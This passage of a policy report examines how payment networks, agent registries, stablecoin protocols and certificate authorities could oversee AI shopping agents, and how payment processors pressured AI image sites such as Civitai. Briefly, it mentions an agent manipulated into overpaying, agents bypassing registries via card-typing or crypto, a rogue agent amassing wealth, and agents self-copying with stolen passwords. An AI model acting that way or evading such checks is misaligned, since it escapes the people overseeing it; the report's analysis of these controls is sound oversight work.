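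*Encoding trust* cites the most specific estimate of agents' share of online shopping, in which a firm called Presenc AI puts it at 0.4% of purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, an agent's average purchase is worth about half the average online purchase. The estimate is for "agent-mediated" purchases, which could include those a person approves at the checkout. Mastercard says a person still gives the final approval in most cases, so the share that agents complete alone is probably lower.

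OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, but had scaled the service back by March 2026 after merchants complained that too few users went on to buy.

Shoppers are also reluctant to let agents pay, though surveys disagree about how reluctant. Mastercard found that 9% of people were open to an agent buying on its own within limits they had set. Visa (2026) found that 23% of Americans trusted generative AI to handle payments. Hadfield and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 42% would let AI do all their shopping in at least one category of product. The questions differ enough to explain much of the spread, since someone might let an agent buy the weekly groceries and nothing else. Visa's press release also reports that 61% would trust Visa itself to handle agents' payments, but the company has a commercial interest in that result.

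Forecasts differ even more. *Encoding trust* quotes a prediction that agents will assist $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030, while the Mastercard report described in The Paypers predicts £370 billion a year.

Businesses may start using agents for payments sooner than households. Visa expects automatic invoice payment to be among the first uses to catch on. In October 2026 it announced a pilot with the payment software companies BILL and Billtrust in which agents carry out transactions for buyers and suppliers (Visa 2026). Invoices suit agents because a company has often already agreed on the supplier, the price and who may approve the payment.

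### What the network learns

Card records already contain the payer, payee and amount. Registering an agent and assigning it a token adds the agent's identity to those records. The issuing bank can then identify the person or organization the agent acts for.

The network or bank can also stop one agent from spending by cancelling its token, while the owner's card keeps working. Removing an agent from the registry could stop it from spending for all its users, which would help if a faulty update made thousands of copies overspend on the same day.

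Card payment records contain little information about a purchase. An ordinary card payment doesn't list the goods, although some business payments include itemised data. The record also leaves out the owner's instructions and the agent's reasons for choosing one seller over another. Card networks can't check anything an agent does without paying, such as breaking into a computer, sending threatening emails or copying itself to another server with a stolen password.

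Card networks also handle only some purchases. Mastercard (2026) told investors that only about a third of consumer transactions were on cards, and that the share was even smaller among businesses. The sawmill may well ask for a bank transfer. In China, companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are building agents into apps that already include both shopping and payment, so a purchase need not go through either American card network.

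### Who pays for the wrong plywood?

A token's spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase but does not ensure that the agent buys what the user wanted. Currency Research's *Pioneering Agentic Payments Technology to Power Commerce in the Age of AI* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to buy the best size 12 running shoes, and it buys 12 pairs, none of them size 12. At $80 a pair, the bill would be $960, within the joinery's $1,000 limit. The agent is registered, the token is valid, the signature is correct and the shop has done nothing wrong.

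Currency Research considers it unclear whether the merchant, user, issuing bank or agent would be liable. Under card rules and American law, the user seems the most likely to pay. The law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but the cap doesn't cover use by someone the cardholder authorised. Lawmakers had people in mind, so a cardholder could argue that software which misunderstood her had no authority to buy 12 pairs. The shop could reply that she appointed the agent and that the shop had no way of knowing what she wanted. For the joinery, the ordinary rules would probably lead to the following outcomes.

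| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to spend more than the token allows | Nobody, because the payment fails |
| A thief misuses the token | The issuing bank, if the token was valid |
| A sawmill sends different plywood from what the agent ordered | The sawmill, through a chargeback |
| A fake sawmill takes the money and disappears | The fake sawmill's bank, through a chargeback |
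| The agent orders goods that break the terms of a signed mandate | Disputed between the agent's publisher, the merchant and the banks |
| The agent orders the wrong plywood within its limit and mandate | The joinery, unless the sawmill accepts returns or the publisher pays |

A signed mandate would help most in the fifth case. If the owner had specified 12 mm plywood and the agent ordered 18 mm, she could prove that the agent broke her instructions. If the mandate had specified only "plywood, up to $1,000", it would help the sawmill prove that the order was allowed.

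Someone may also try to exploit a shopper's agent. *Encoding trust* describes a viral video in which a person manipulated an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A monthly limit of $1,000 would have allowed two such purchases. A limit on each item's price would have prevented this, but the owner would have to set one for everything the agent might buy.

Chargebacks work partly because people make few purchases by mistake. Currency Research warns that agents could make thousands of transactions, which would leave banks with far more disputes unrelated to fraud. Consumers and merchants also want different things from the rules. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 28% of consumers looked for clear liability and 44% of merchants wanted strong protection against unauthorised transactions. Making the agent's publisher pay for misread instructions would put the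 cost on the party best able to fix the software. The card networks would have to write that into their registration terms, since a publisher is not a party to an ordinary card payment.

### Agents that don't register

An agent can avoid the registry by typing the user's card details into a shop's checkout page, as a person would. Currency Research notes that some agents do this, and the shop may never know that an agent was involved. The issuing bank still records the payment, but the record doesn't identify the agent, and the only spending limit is the card's own.

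Merchants could turn away every automated visitor that lacks a valid signature, but they would lose sales. Visa says that bot detection can mistakenly block legitimate purchases. While so few agents are registered, most merchants have little reason to be strict. The registry is therefore best at identifying agents whose publishers want to be identified.

Agents can also pay without a card. A stablecoin is a digital token on a blockchain that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web with stablecoins. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", an error code that the web's designers reserved long ago. When an agent requests a paid web page or piece of data, the server replies with the price and a payment address. The agent's digital wallet signs a transfer.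 The server checks the transfer, or has another company check it, and then sends the agent the page or data.

The agent needs a wallet with money in it, but it doesn't need a card, bank account or registration. This is also convenient for honest uses. The joinery's agent might pay a tenth of a cent for each of 500 timber prices, and the fixed part of a typical card fee on each payment would be far more than the price of the data.

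The number of x402 payments is a poor measure of how much agents buy. Developers send test payments, speculators use the protocol to trade new crypto tokens, and anyone with two wallets can pay themselves. Passing the same dollar back and forth a million times creates a million payments and costs only the blockchain's fees. To correct for this, an analyst would have to remove transfers between wallets controlled by the same party, then work out which of the remaining buyers were agents. The blockchain doesn't record who owns a wallet or whether a person is using it, so even the corrected number would be an estimate.

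Large stablecoin totals can also mislead because some don't measure agents' shopping. Visa (2026) reports that in March 2026 it was settling stablecoins at a rate of about $7 billion a year, but that money moves between Visa and banks. It is also only about 0.04% of the payments on Visa's network, which now exceed $4 trillion a quarter.

Cards and stablecoins are becoming less separate. When Visa launched its protocol, it said it was working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402. It has also demonstrated a tool that lets agents pay for digital services with card tokens from the command line. Mastercard is working with more than 30 companies on a service called Agent Pay for Machines, according to its *Earnings review Q2 2026* (2026). If such services can make tiny payments cheaply, fewer honest developers will need to leave the card system.

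### Would strict limits push agents towards crypto?

Hadfield and colleagues worry that a malicious person might tell an agent to gather as much money as possible, or that a rogue agent might do so on its own, faster than regulators could react. They point out that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents pay and don't address the accumulation of wealth. One remedy would be to heavily restrict agents' access to payment systems, with compliance checks, limits on the kinds of transaction and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

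They also recognize that this could backfire by pushing agents into cryptocurrency, which they consider particularly dangerous because anyone can start using it, nothing ties a wallet to a person, transactions can't be reversed, and few authorities monitor it. Overseers would then lose sight of payments that banks had been recording.

The warning is persuasive about barriers to entry but much less so about spending limits. If the joinery's owner caps her agent at $1,000 a month, neither she nor the agent gains anything from moving to crypto, because she wants the cap. Someone who uses an agent for extortion would probably avoid cards at any limit, because a card can be traced to a bank that knows its customer. The agents most likely to move to crypto are lawful ones whose publishers find registration too slow or expensive. That is a reason to make registration easy and leave the limits in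 place.

Spending limits still do little to restrict the accumulation of wealth, because they cap what an agent spends, not what it earns. They also apply to one token at a time, so a person with 1,000 agents, each allowed $500, can spend $500,000. An issuing bank could add up spending across all the tokens on one customer's account, but a customer with cards from ten banks would be harder to track. The card networks might be able to detect the pattern, because they handle payments from many banks.

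Stablecoins are also easier to control than Hadfield and colleagues' description of cryptocurrency implies. Large issuers can freeze coins at a particular address, and most people convert coins into ordinary money through an exchange that checks its customers. Neither control helps much if the agent spends its coins directly on servers or on other agents' services.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies could train their models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. As a first step, they prefer this over extending know-your-customer (KYC) checks across the economy, which they think would be onerous and hard to apply evenly. The training would be inexpensive, and it might stop a badly supervised agent from using cryptocurrency without being told to. But it would not stop a criminal, who could tell the model to use it or retrain an open-weight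 model.

### The networks' own interests

Visa and Mastercard decide which agents to register and earn more when those agents spend. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes them as competing to control the rules for authenticating and authorising agents, as well as to carry more payments. McInerney told investors in July that agents would expand Visa's market. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said agentic commerce "means more transactions" and that he expected cards to prevail in it, according to Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Focuses on Gains in Crypto And Agentic Commerce* (2026).

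This motive partly supports oversight. People won't let agents use their cards if fraud is common, so the networks have good reason to keep thieves out. They have less reason to reject an agent that persuades people to buy too much, as long as few buyers complain.

The card networks also have a reason to be wary of agents that save money on payments. *Encoding trust* includes recommending the cheapest way to pay an invoice among the tasks a company's agent might do. For a large timber order, that would often be a bank transfer, which would earn the card network nothing. Neither network is known to have refused an agent on these grounds, but each would be judging applicants that could take business away from it.

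Competition and shared standards reduce the danger somewhat. Google, OpenAI and Stripe have their own payment protocols. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Google has handed AP2 to the alliance and Mastercard has handed over Verifiable Intent. The alliance's members include Google and both card networks, so this spreads control across the industry but gives little of it to users or governments.

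Visa's standard is open, so anyone can read how its signatures work, but Visa still decides which agents get onto the list. Its *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* is addressed to merchants who want to recognise "Visa-approved AI agents". If governments came to rely on these registries, they could require published admission criteria, reasons for each refusal and an appeal to somebody outside the network.

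The purchase records are also commercially valuable. Mastercard told investors that processing more transactions gives it more data for the other services it sells, and Visa is adding details to its tokens about the type of transaction, where the token is used and who is paying. An investigator would want the same details after a fraud, but the networks would also have a running record of which suppliers the joinery's agent uses and what it pays them. Rival joineries might buy analysis based on that data.

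## Payment companies that refuse service to AI businesses

Card networks decide which merchants can take cards and which agents can pay. A website that loses its card payments can lose most of its income within days, and this threat has already changed what AI image sites allow.

### How a merchant loses its card payments

A merchant that accepts Mastercard has a contract with its own bank rather than with Mastercard. The contract is often made through a payment processor such as Stripe, which handles the transactions. Mastercard's rules bind the bank, and the bank has to make the merchant follow them.

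Mastercard's (2025) rule 5.12.7 prohibits transactions that are illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage its goodwill. Its examples include images of nonconsensual sexual behaviour, but the rule also covers any other material that Mastercard considers unacceptable, so a merchant can break it by selling something lawful.

Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) describes how the network enforces this.

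1. *Take a complaint.* Police, government agencies, copyright holders, trade groups, cardholders and other "stakeholders" can all report a merchant.
2. *Notify the bank.* If Mastercard finds a violation, the bank has five business days to investigate and reply, or two if the complaint came from a government body.
3. *Fine the bank.* The fine can be $200,000 for each merchant. A bank that can prove the violation began less than 80 days before the notice may instead pay $2,500 a day, which would reach the same $200,000 on the 80th day.
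4. *Reduce the fine for speed.* If the activity stops within two business days, Mastercard may take 75% off for a bank that uses an approved monitoring firm, and 25% off for other banks. After that there is no discount.
5. *List the merchant.* A bank that drops a merchant for illegal sales or for breaking Mastercard's rules must add it to a shared list within five days.

If the full fine applies and an approved monitoring firm is involved, the bank could save $150,000 by ending the activity on the second day instead of the third. A bank that earns much less than that from a small website has little reason to take a third day to check whether the complaint was fair.

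Other banks must check the list before they accept a merchant, though they may still accept one that is listed. An entry stays on the list for five years and can include the owners' names. Mastercard removes an entry early only if the bank added it by mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has fixed the problem. No court is involved, and Mastercard's investigation procedure doesn't include a hearing for the merchant.

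### What Civitai changed

Civitai is a site where people share AI image models and generate pictures, paying with an on-site currency called Buzz. The technology news site 404 Media repeatedly reported that people used Civitai to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Payment companies tolerated this for some time. According to 404 Media's *Stripe cuts off platform used by dominatrixes*, Stripe handled Civitai's payments despite banning adult content, while restricting a gift site popular with sex workers.

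By spring 2025, payment processors were pressuring Civitai. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and fetishes involving bodily excretions. Civitai also stopped people from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

These concessions didn't satisfy the processor. On 20 May Civitai announced that it would lose card payments on 23 May, but the processor left a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership.

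Civitai then banned all content showing real people. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* quotes the company's explanation that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week.

404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* notes that Civitai had investors to fall back on, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The company sold annual memberships in the last days before card payments stopped. It planned to take cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and expected card payments to return in June. In October 2025 it relaunched Civitai Green, a version without sexual content, as a separate site that takes cards (Civitai, 2025). The original site still allows sexual images. Civitai advertised "traditional payment options" as a feature of Green, which suggests that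 the original site still couldn't take cards.

Tensor.Art, another image site, "temporarily" restricted AI models that generate pornography or images of celebrities, and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Civitai's case is strong evidence that losing card payments can change a company's policy quickly. Its search for a new processor led it to ban images of real people within days, which years of bad publicity might not have done. The case is much weaker evidence that people now make fewer such images, because anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Civitai also banned some content that had nothing to do with real people's likenesses, such as diaper fetishes.

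### The attorneys general's letters

Attorneys general from 44 states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple on 22 August 2025 about sexual deepfakes, AI-generated images that show real people without their consent (State Attorneys General, 2025). They asked each company to explain how it finds and cuts off sellers of deepfake tools and content, and to commit to doing more. They wanted companies to look for such sellers instead of waiting for complaints. They cited Civitai's reported loss of its payment processor as an example of action they welcomed.

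Mastercard told Payments Dive that it has "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigates specific cases it sees or learns about. Mastercard was describing its existing practice and promised nothing new. The other companies did not immediately comment. Their formal answers and any count of the sellers they have dropped don't appear to be public, so the effect of the letter is unknown. The same officials sent a similar letter to search engines, and sellers also reach customers through app stores.

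The attorneys general said they had "the utmost respect" for the companies' rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. But one of them, Alan Wilson of South Carolina, publicly warned the companies of "potential legal consequences" in *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025). American courts treat persuasion and threats differently. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that an Illinois sheriff had violated the First Amendment by pressing Visa and Mastercard to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site.

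States have enlisted payment companies before. In the early 2000s, they worked with card companies to stop teenagers from buying cigarettes online, an effort the California Attorney General credits with some progress. More recently, a coalition of states, territories and New York City asked payment companies to block sales of illegal e-cigarettes, according to Steptoe's *State payments enforcement trends*.

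### WikiLeaks, Steam and itch.io

In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. Mastercard cited its ban on facilitating illegal acts, and PayPal pointed to a letter in which the State Department called WikiLeaks' conduct illegal, though no court had ruled that it was. In 2011 WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered the card networks' local partner to process donations again.

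The pressure on computer games in July 2025 came from Collective Shout, a group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls in media. It had lobbied payment companies about games with sexual content. Valve removed some adult games from Steam, its online store. A smaller store, itch.io, hid its adult content from search results to "prioritize our relationship with our payment partners", as quoted in JikGuard's *Valve pushes back after Mastercard denies quashing adult content on game platforms*. Itch.io later began to restore free adult games, which don't need a payment company.

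Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it "has not evaluated any game" or required restrictions on game sites. It says it allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to have controls against unlawful ones.

Valve gave a different account in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve said it had told the processors that it tries to distribute only legal games. The processors rejected this policy, citing Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand. Valve had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard communicated only with the processors and their banks.

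Both accounts could be true. Mastercard may never have looked at a game, because a processor that fears a fine will apply the rule for it, perhaps more strictly than Mastercard would. However, Mastercard's claim that it allows all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets it prohibit lawful purchases that harm its brand.

These cases are good evidence of capture. A rule meant to keep crime off a card network ended up restricting a publisher that had angered the US government, as well as games that a campaign group disliked. The group didn't have to persuade a legislature, a court or even Valve to get the games restricted.

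### Is the speed worth it?

The best argument for letting payment companies act alone is that courts are too slow. Someone selling deepfake tools may be anonymous, live abroad and reopen under another name. A prosecutor might need months to identify the seller, while a bank can cut off the income in two days. Delay also does more harm to the person in a deepfake, who can't recall an image that thousands of people have copied, than to a merchant, who can make up lost sales later.

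The objection is that merchants get little notice, little explanation and no independent appeal. Civitai was given three days' notice but had only two. Valve couldn't speak to the company whose rule it had supposedly broken. A merchant on the shared list can learn which bank listed it and the reason code, and the bank must answer a removal request within 30 days. But the bank is reviewing its own decision, and Mastercard can penalise it for failing to list a merchant.

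Mastercard already demands better procedures from some merchants than it offers them. Adult sites that take its cards must resolve complaints within seven business days. If a person shown in a video says their consent is legally void and the site disagrees, the site must pay for a neutral body to decide. Mastercard could give merchants a similar right. A bank could still suspend payments at once, but it would have to give its reasons in writing and restore service if an outside reviewer found the complaint unfounded.

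The need to act quickly also varies. It is greatest for sexual images of real people, which can spread during a legal dispute. It was much weaker for games that had been on sale for some time and involved only invented characters, where taking a few weeks to review them would have done little harm.

### The fair-banking order and what it leaves possible

While the states were asking payment companies to refuse more merchants, the federal government was telling banks to do the opposite. *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), President Trump's order of 7 August 2025, published in the Federal Register, opposes "debanking", the denial of financial services for improper reasons. These reasons include a customer's political or religious beliefs, and lawful business activities that a provider "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". Under the order, providers should instead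 base decisions on an individual, objective assessment of risk.

The order gave bank regulators 180 days to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance for inspecting banks, and 120 days to look for banks with improper policies. It accuses earlier regulators of pressuring banks to drop lawful but disfavoured industries. Some regulators had already begun removing reputation risk, according to Sidley's *President Trump Signs “Fair Banking” Executive Order* (2025). Covington's *Executive order raises temperature on debanking issues* (2025) notes that the order affects more kinds of institution than a fair-access rule from the end of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold.

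By the end of March 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had warned payment companies that they could face investigation if they denied service over political or religious views. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* connects the warning to the Steam case, but sexual content is not obviously a political or religious view.

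Payment companies can still drop a merchant for illegal sales, fraud or too many chargebacks. The order directs regulators to stop considering reputation risk, but it doesn't cancel a card network's private rule against damage to its brand. It also gives merchants no right they could enforce in court, so Civitai couldn't use it to sue its processor.

It is less clear whether a bank may refuse a lawful AI business because of what it sells. A bank that dropped every site hosting open-weight models because its directors disapproved of them might breach the policy, depending on whether "for political reasons" applies to "disagrees with" as well as "disfavors". A bank that dropped one such site after finding high fraud there would have a strong case. Sellers of deepfake software fall between these cases. The Take It Down Act, a federal law enacted in May 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual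 deepfakes within 48 hours of a request, but a seller whose software only makes the image for a customer may not count as a platform.

### Which AI businesses need card payments

Refusing service works best against a business that sells openly to the public, depends on card payments and has few other sources of money. Many small image sites fit this description. The largest AI developers take cards too, but they also have investors, and their corporate customers can pay by bank transfer. Visa and Mastercard have a reason to be lenient with these developers because they want to work with them on purchases made by AI agents.

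The method misses anyone who doesn't need to sell. A person who downloads a free image model and runs it at home doesn't need a merchant's bank, and a government can fund its own hackers. Sellers can ask for payment in stablecoins, although fewer customers have them. Others disguise their sales by putting them through another merchant's account. Mastercard calls this transaction laundering and encourages banks to hire firms to look for it.

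Banks are also poorly equipped to judge most of the risks that AI oversight addresses. A bank employee can see that a website sells sexual deepfakes, but can't tell whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Refusing service is also an imprecise way to stop a particular agent. If a bank dropped the publisher of the joinery's app because another customer's agent had committed fraud, the publisher could no longer charge any of its customers by card. The joinery might then lose its agent, and the fraudster could move to another app.

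## Certificate authorities and what a certificate proves

Certificate authorities supply nearly every website with certificates, usually without learning who runs the site. A website that loses its certificate can hardly reach anyone, because browsers show a full-page warning in its place. Losing card payments is less disruptive because the site can stay online.

### How a website gets a certificate

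The joinery's agent needs a certificate for the website where sawmills post their quotes. Software on its server would get one in five steps.

1. *Make a key pair.* The server creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can show to anyone. Whoever has the public key can verify a signature from the private key.
2. *Send a request.* The server sends the authority its public key and the domain name it wants to use.
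3. *Prove control of the name.* The authority supplies a random code, and the server publishes it at that web address or in the domain's public settings. The authority looks for the code from several places on the internet, because an attacker who misdirected traffic near one of them could otherwise pass the check.
4. *Get a signature.* The authority puts the domain name, the public key and an expiry date into a certificate and signs it.
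5. *Link the certificate to a root.* The authority signs with an "intermediate" key. A root certificate, which comes with the browser, vouches for that key. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, describes how a browser follows this chain upwards until it reaches a root it trusts.

The browser repeats its checks on every visit. It follows the chain, confirms that the certificate matches the address the visitor asked for, and checks the expiry date. The server also has to sign fresh data, which proves that it holds the private key and hasn't just copied another site's certificate. The browser and server then agree on keys for encrypting the connection.

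### Domain names and company names

Most authorities check only who controls the domain. The resulting "domain-validated" certificates made up 96.8% of the total in early 2026, according to *We Analyzed 8.7 Billion SSL Certificates in Q1 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post that uses Cloudflare data.

Other certificates also name a legal organisation. The authority looks the organisation up in official records, and for the strictest kind, "extended validation", it also confirms that the applicant is authorised to act for it. An overseer trying to find an agent's principal would much prefer these certificates. Encryption Consulting, which sells certificate software, points out that most browsers no longer show the organisation's name in the address bar, so website visitors rarely benefit from them.

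Company names can mislead too. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The payment company Stripe is a different business, but Carroll's company was real and the certificate authority had followed its rules.

A phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal money or passwords, can get a valid certificate even more easily. A fraudster registers a domain name that looks like a sawmill's, proves control of it and copies the sawmill's pages. The certificate passes the browser's check because the visitor has reached the server that the address names. If the joinery's agent pays a deposit there, encryption stops others from reading the card details in transit, but the fraudster still receives them.

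Phishing sites commonly obtain valid certificates. Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store counted 15,270 certificates that the free authority Let's Encrypt had issued between January 2016 and March 2017 for domain names containing "PayPal". From a sample, he estimated that about 97% belonged to phishing sites. His employer resold competing certificates, but anyone could check the count in public records.

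Let's Encrypt has long argued that certificate authorities are badly placed to police websites. They see a domain name when they issue a certificate, and the site's owner can change its content a minute later. Browsers check addresses against separate lists of dangerous sites. It would make sense to keep these two jobs separate for agents too, because an agent's credentials can't show how it will behave.

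### How encryption became nearly universal

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted pages rose from 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. Excluding private addresses, the encrypted share in late 2025 was nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

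Firefox's figures are lower, at about 80% worldwide and 95% in the United States, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt. The two browsers have different users and may count differently, so the figure for the whole web is probably somewhere in between.

Let's Encrypt removed the main obstacles website owners faced in getting a certificate, which were price and effort. It issued its first certificate in September 2015, free of charge and without human involvement. By late 2025 it served more than 700 million websites and issued ten million certificates on some days (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*). In early 2026 it issued 54.4% of all certificates.

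The checks are cheap because they establish little. A computer can look for a code on a website in seconds, which costs far less than a bank's review of a customer. If authorities had to find the beneficial owner of every site, they could not issue ten million free certificates a day.

Browser makers pressed websites to adopt encryption. In 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not Secure". Since October 2026 it has also asked all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site, as *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains. Free certificates and stronger warnings arrived during the same few years, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. They probably depended on each other, since a warning is more reasonable when the site's owner can fix the problem for free.

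Google also waited until few sites were left to warn about. When Thompson and colleagues tested the new setting, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

### Is there a similar lever for agents?

Free, automatic registration would be fairly easy to copy, at least if it proved only that the registrant controls a domain or an app. The pressure to register would be harder to reproduce, because merchants that turn away unregistered agents lose sales. Companies such as Cloudflare, which stand between visitors and many websites, come closest to the position of a browser maker.

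A browser can always detect when a website has no certificate, but a website often can't tell whether a visitor without a credential is an agent or a person. Websites might therefore have to require credentials from human visitors too, which would reduce those visitors' privacy.

A strict rule would also come too early, because few agents are registered yet and it would mainly block honest ones.

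### DigiNotar and the public logs

Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority endangers every site. In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, according to the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the break-in for the Dutch government.

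DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month but told neither the public nor the browser makers. The news came out in late August, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum why Chrome was rejecting Gmail's certificate. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys to expect on Google's own sites, a protection most other websites lacked. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and within a month it was bankrupt.

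Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each certificate to independent logs, whose operators can add entries but cannot delete any without being detected. Each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. The logs took in 10.94 billion certificates in the first quarter of 2026.

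A log lets the owner of a domain, or anyone else who watches the log, notice a false certificate soon after an authority issues it, but it doesn't prevent the authority from issuing it. Similar logs for agents' credentials could help the joinery discover that someone had registered an agent in its name, though they might also show competitors which agents it uses.

### The removal of Symantec and Entrust

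Logs helped reveal that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates improperly. In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said its staff had made it for testing, and a wider search found many more. In 2017 Google's engineers accused Symantec of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates, a number that Symantec called greatly exaggerated.

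Symantec had accounted for more than 30% of valid certificates in early 2015, so Chrome couldn't stop trusting them all at once without disrupting much of the web. Google withdrew trust in stages that ended in October 2018. Symantec meanwhile sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Browser makers stopped trusting the certificate authority Entrust even though it had not suffered a break-in. In June 2024 Google cited years of rule violations and broken promises to improve, including slow replacement of faulty certificates. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates that November but kept accepting older ones until they expired. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) describes this approach as the usual way to phase out an authority. Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also withdrew trust, and Entrust sold its certificate business in 2025.

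These removals are better evidence of effective discipline than bank fines for money laundering violations, because a bank can pay a fine and keep operating, while an authority that Chrome rejects has almost nothing left to sell. Browser makers can be strict because website owners can get certificates from another authority. But browser makers still give large authorities more time than small ones before removing them.

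### Why revocation works poorly

If someone steals a website's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers then have to find out that it was revoked. For years they could ask the authority about each certificate, but this slowed pages down and revealed to the authority which sites people visited. If no answer came, most browsers opened the page anyway, so an attacker who controlled the connection could keep using a revoked certificate by blocking the answer.

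Browser makers now send out their own lists of revoked certificates. These lists work quickly in an emergency, as a case in October 2026 showed. A researcher reported that the private keys of eight intermediate certificates from the authority eMudhra were exposed. According to Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, anyone could recover the keys in under a second and then impersonate any website.

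Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day of the report. Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome users didn't have to update or restart their browsers.

Many other programs ignore revocation lists and needed a software update to stop trusting the exposed certificates. This matters for agents, which often fetch web pages through programming tools instead of a browser. An agent on a server in the joinery's workshop that nobody had updated could keep trusting those certificates long after the owner's laptop had stopped.

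In September 2026 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, was still discussing why authorities revoke certificates and which problems revocation should solve.

### Shorter lifetimes

Its members have agreed to make certificates expire sooner, so that a stolen key is useful for less time even if nobody notices a revocation. Apple proposed the change, and 25 of the 30 authorities that voted were in favour (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The dates in the table below come from DigiCert. The last column assumes that a thief steals the key at a random moment and that the owner changes it only when the certificate expires.

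| Certificate issued | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

Authorities must also check control of the domain more often. They can currently rely on an earlier check for 200 days (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), and this will eventually fall to 10 days (Wilson, *Voting Period Begins*, 2025). Frequent checks help when a domain changes hands. If the joinery let its domain lapse and a stranger bought it, the joinery could still hold a valid certificate for the stranger's website.

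Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and webhosting.today (2026) reports that this will drop to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028. By 2029, owners who renew by hand will have about eight times as much work as before the cuts began, while those with automatic renewal should notice little difference.

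Expiry is also a promising substitute for revoking agents' credentials, but a 47-day lifetime would be far too long because an agent can empty an account in minutes.

### Who decides which authorities count

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla largely control the lists of trusted roots. They agree minimum standards with the certificate authorities, but each can add its own requirements. Google reserves the right to act "as it deems appropriate and at its sole discretion".

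On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject any certificate whose chain includes an authority with a "P-256" key, a common type. Roughly one in four unexpired certificates depends on such an authority, though Hurst expects nearly all of these certificates to expire before the deadline.

Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that American security agencies had just warned of discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography in use. The decision may well be prudent, but it means that one company can change the rules for a quarter of the web's certificates in little more than three months.

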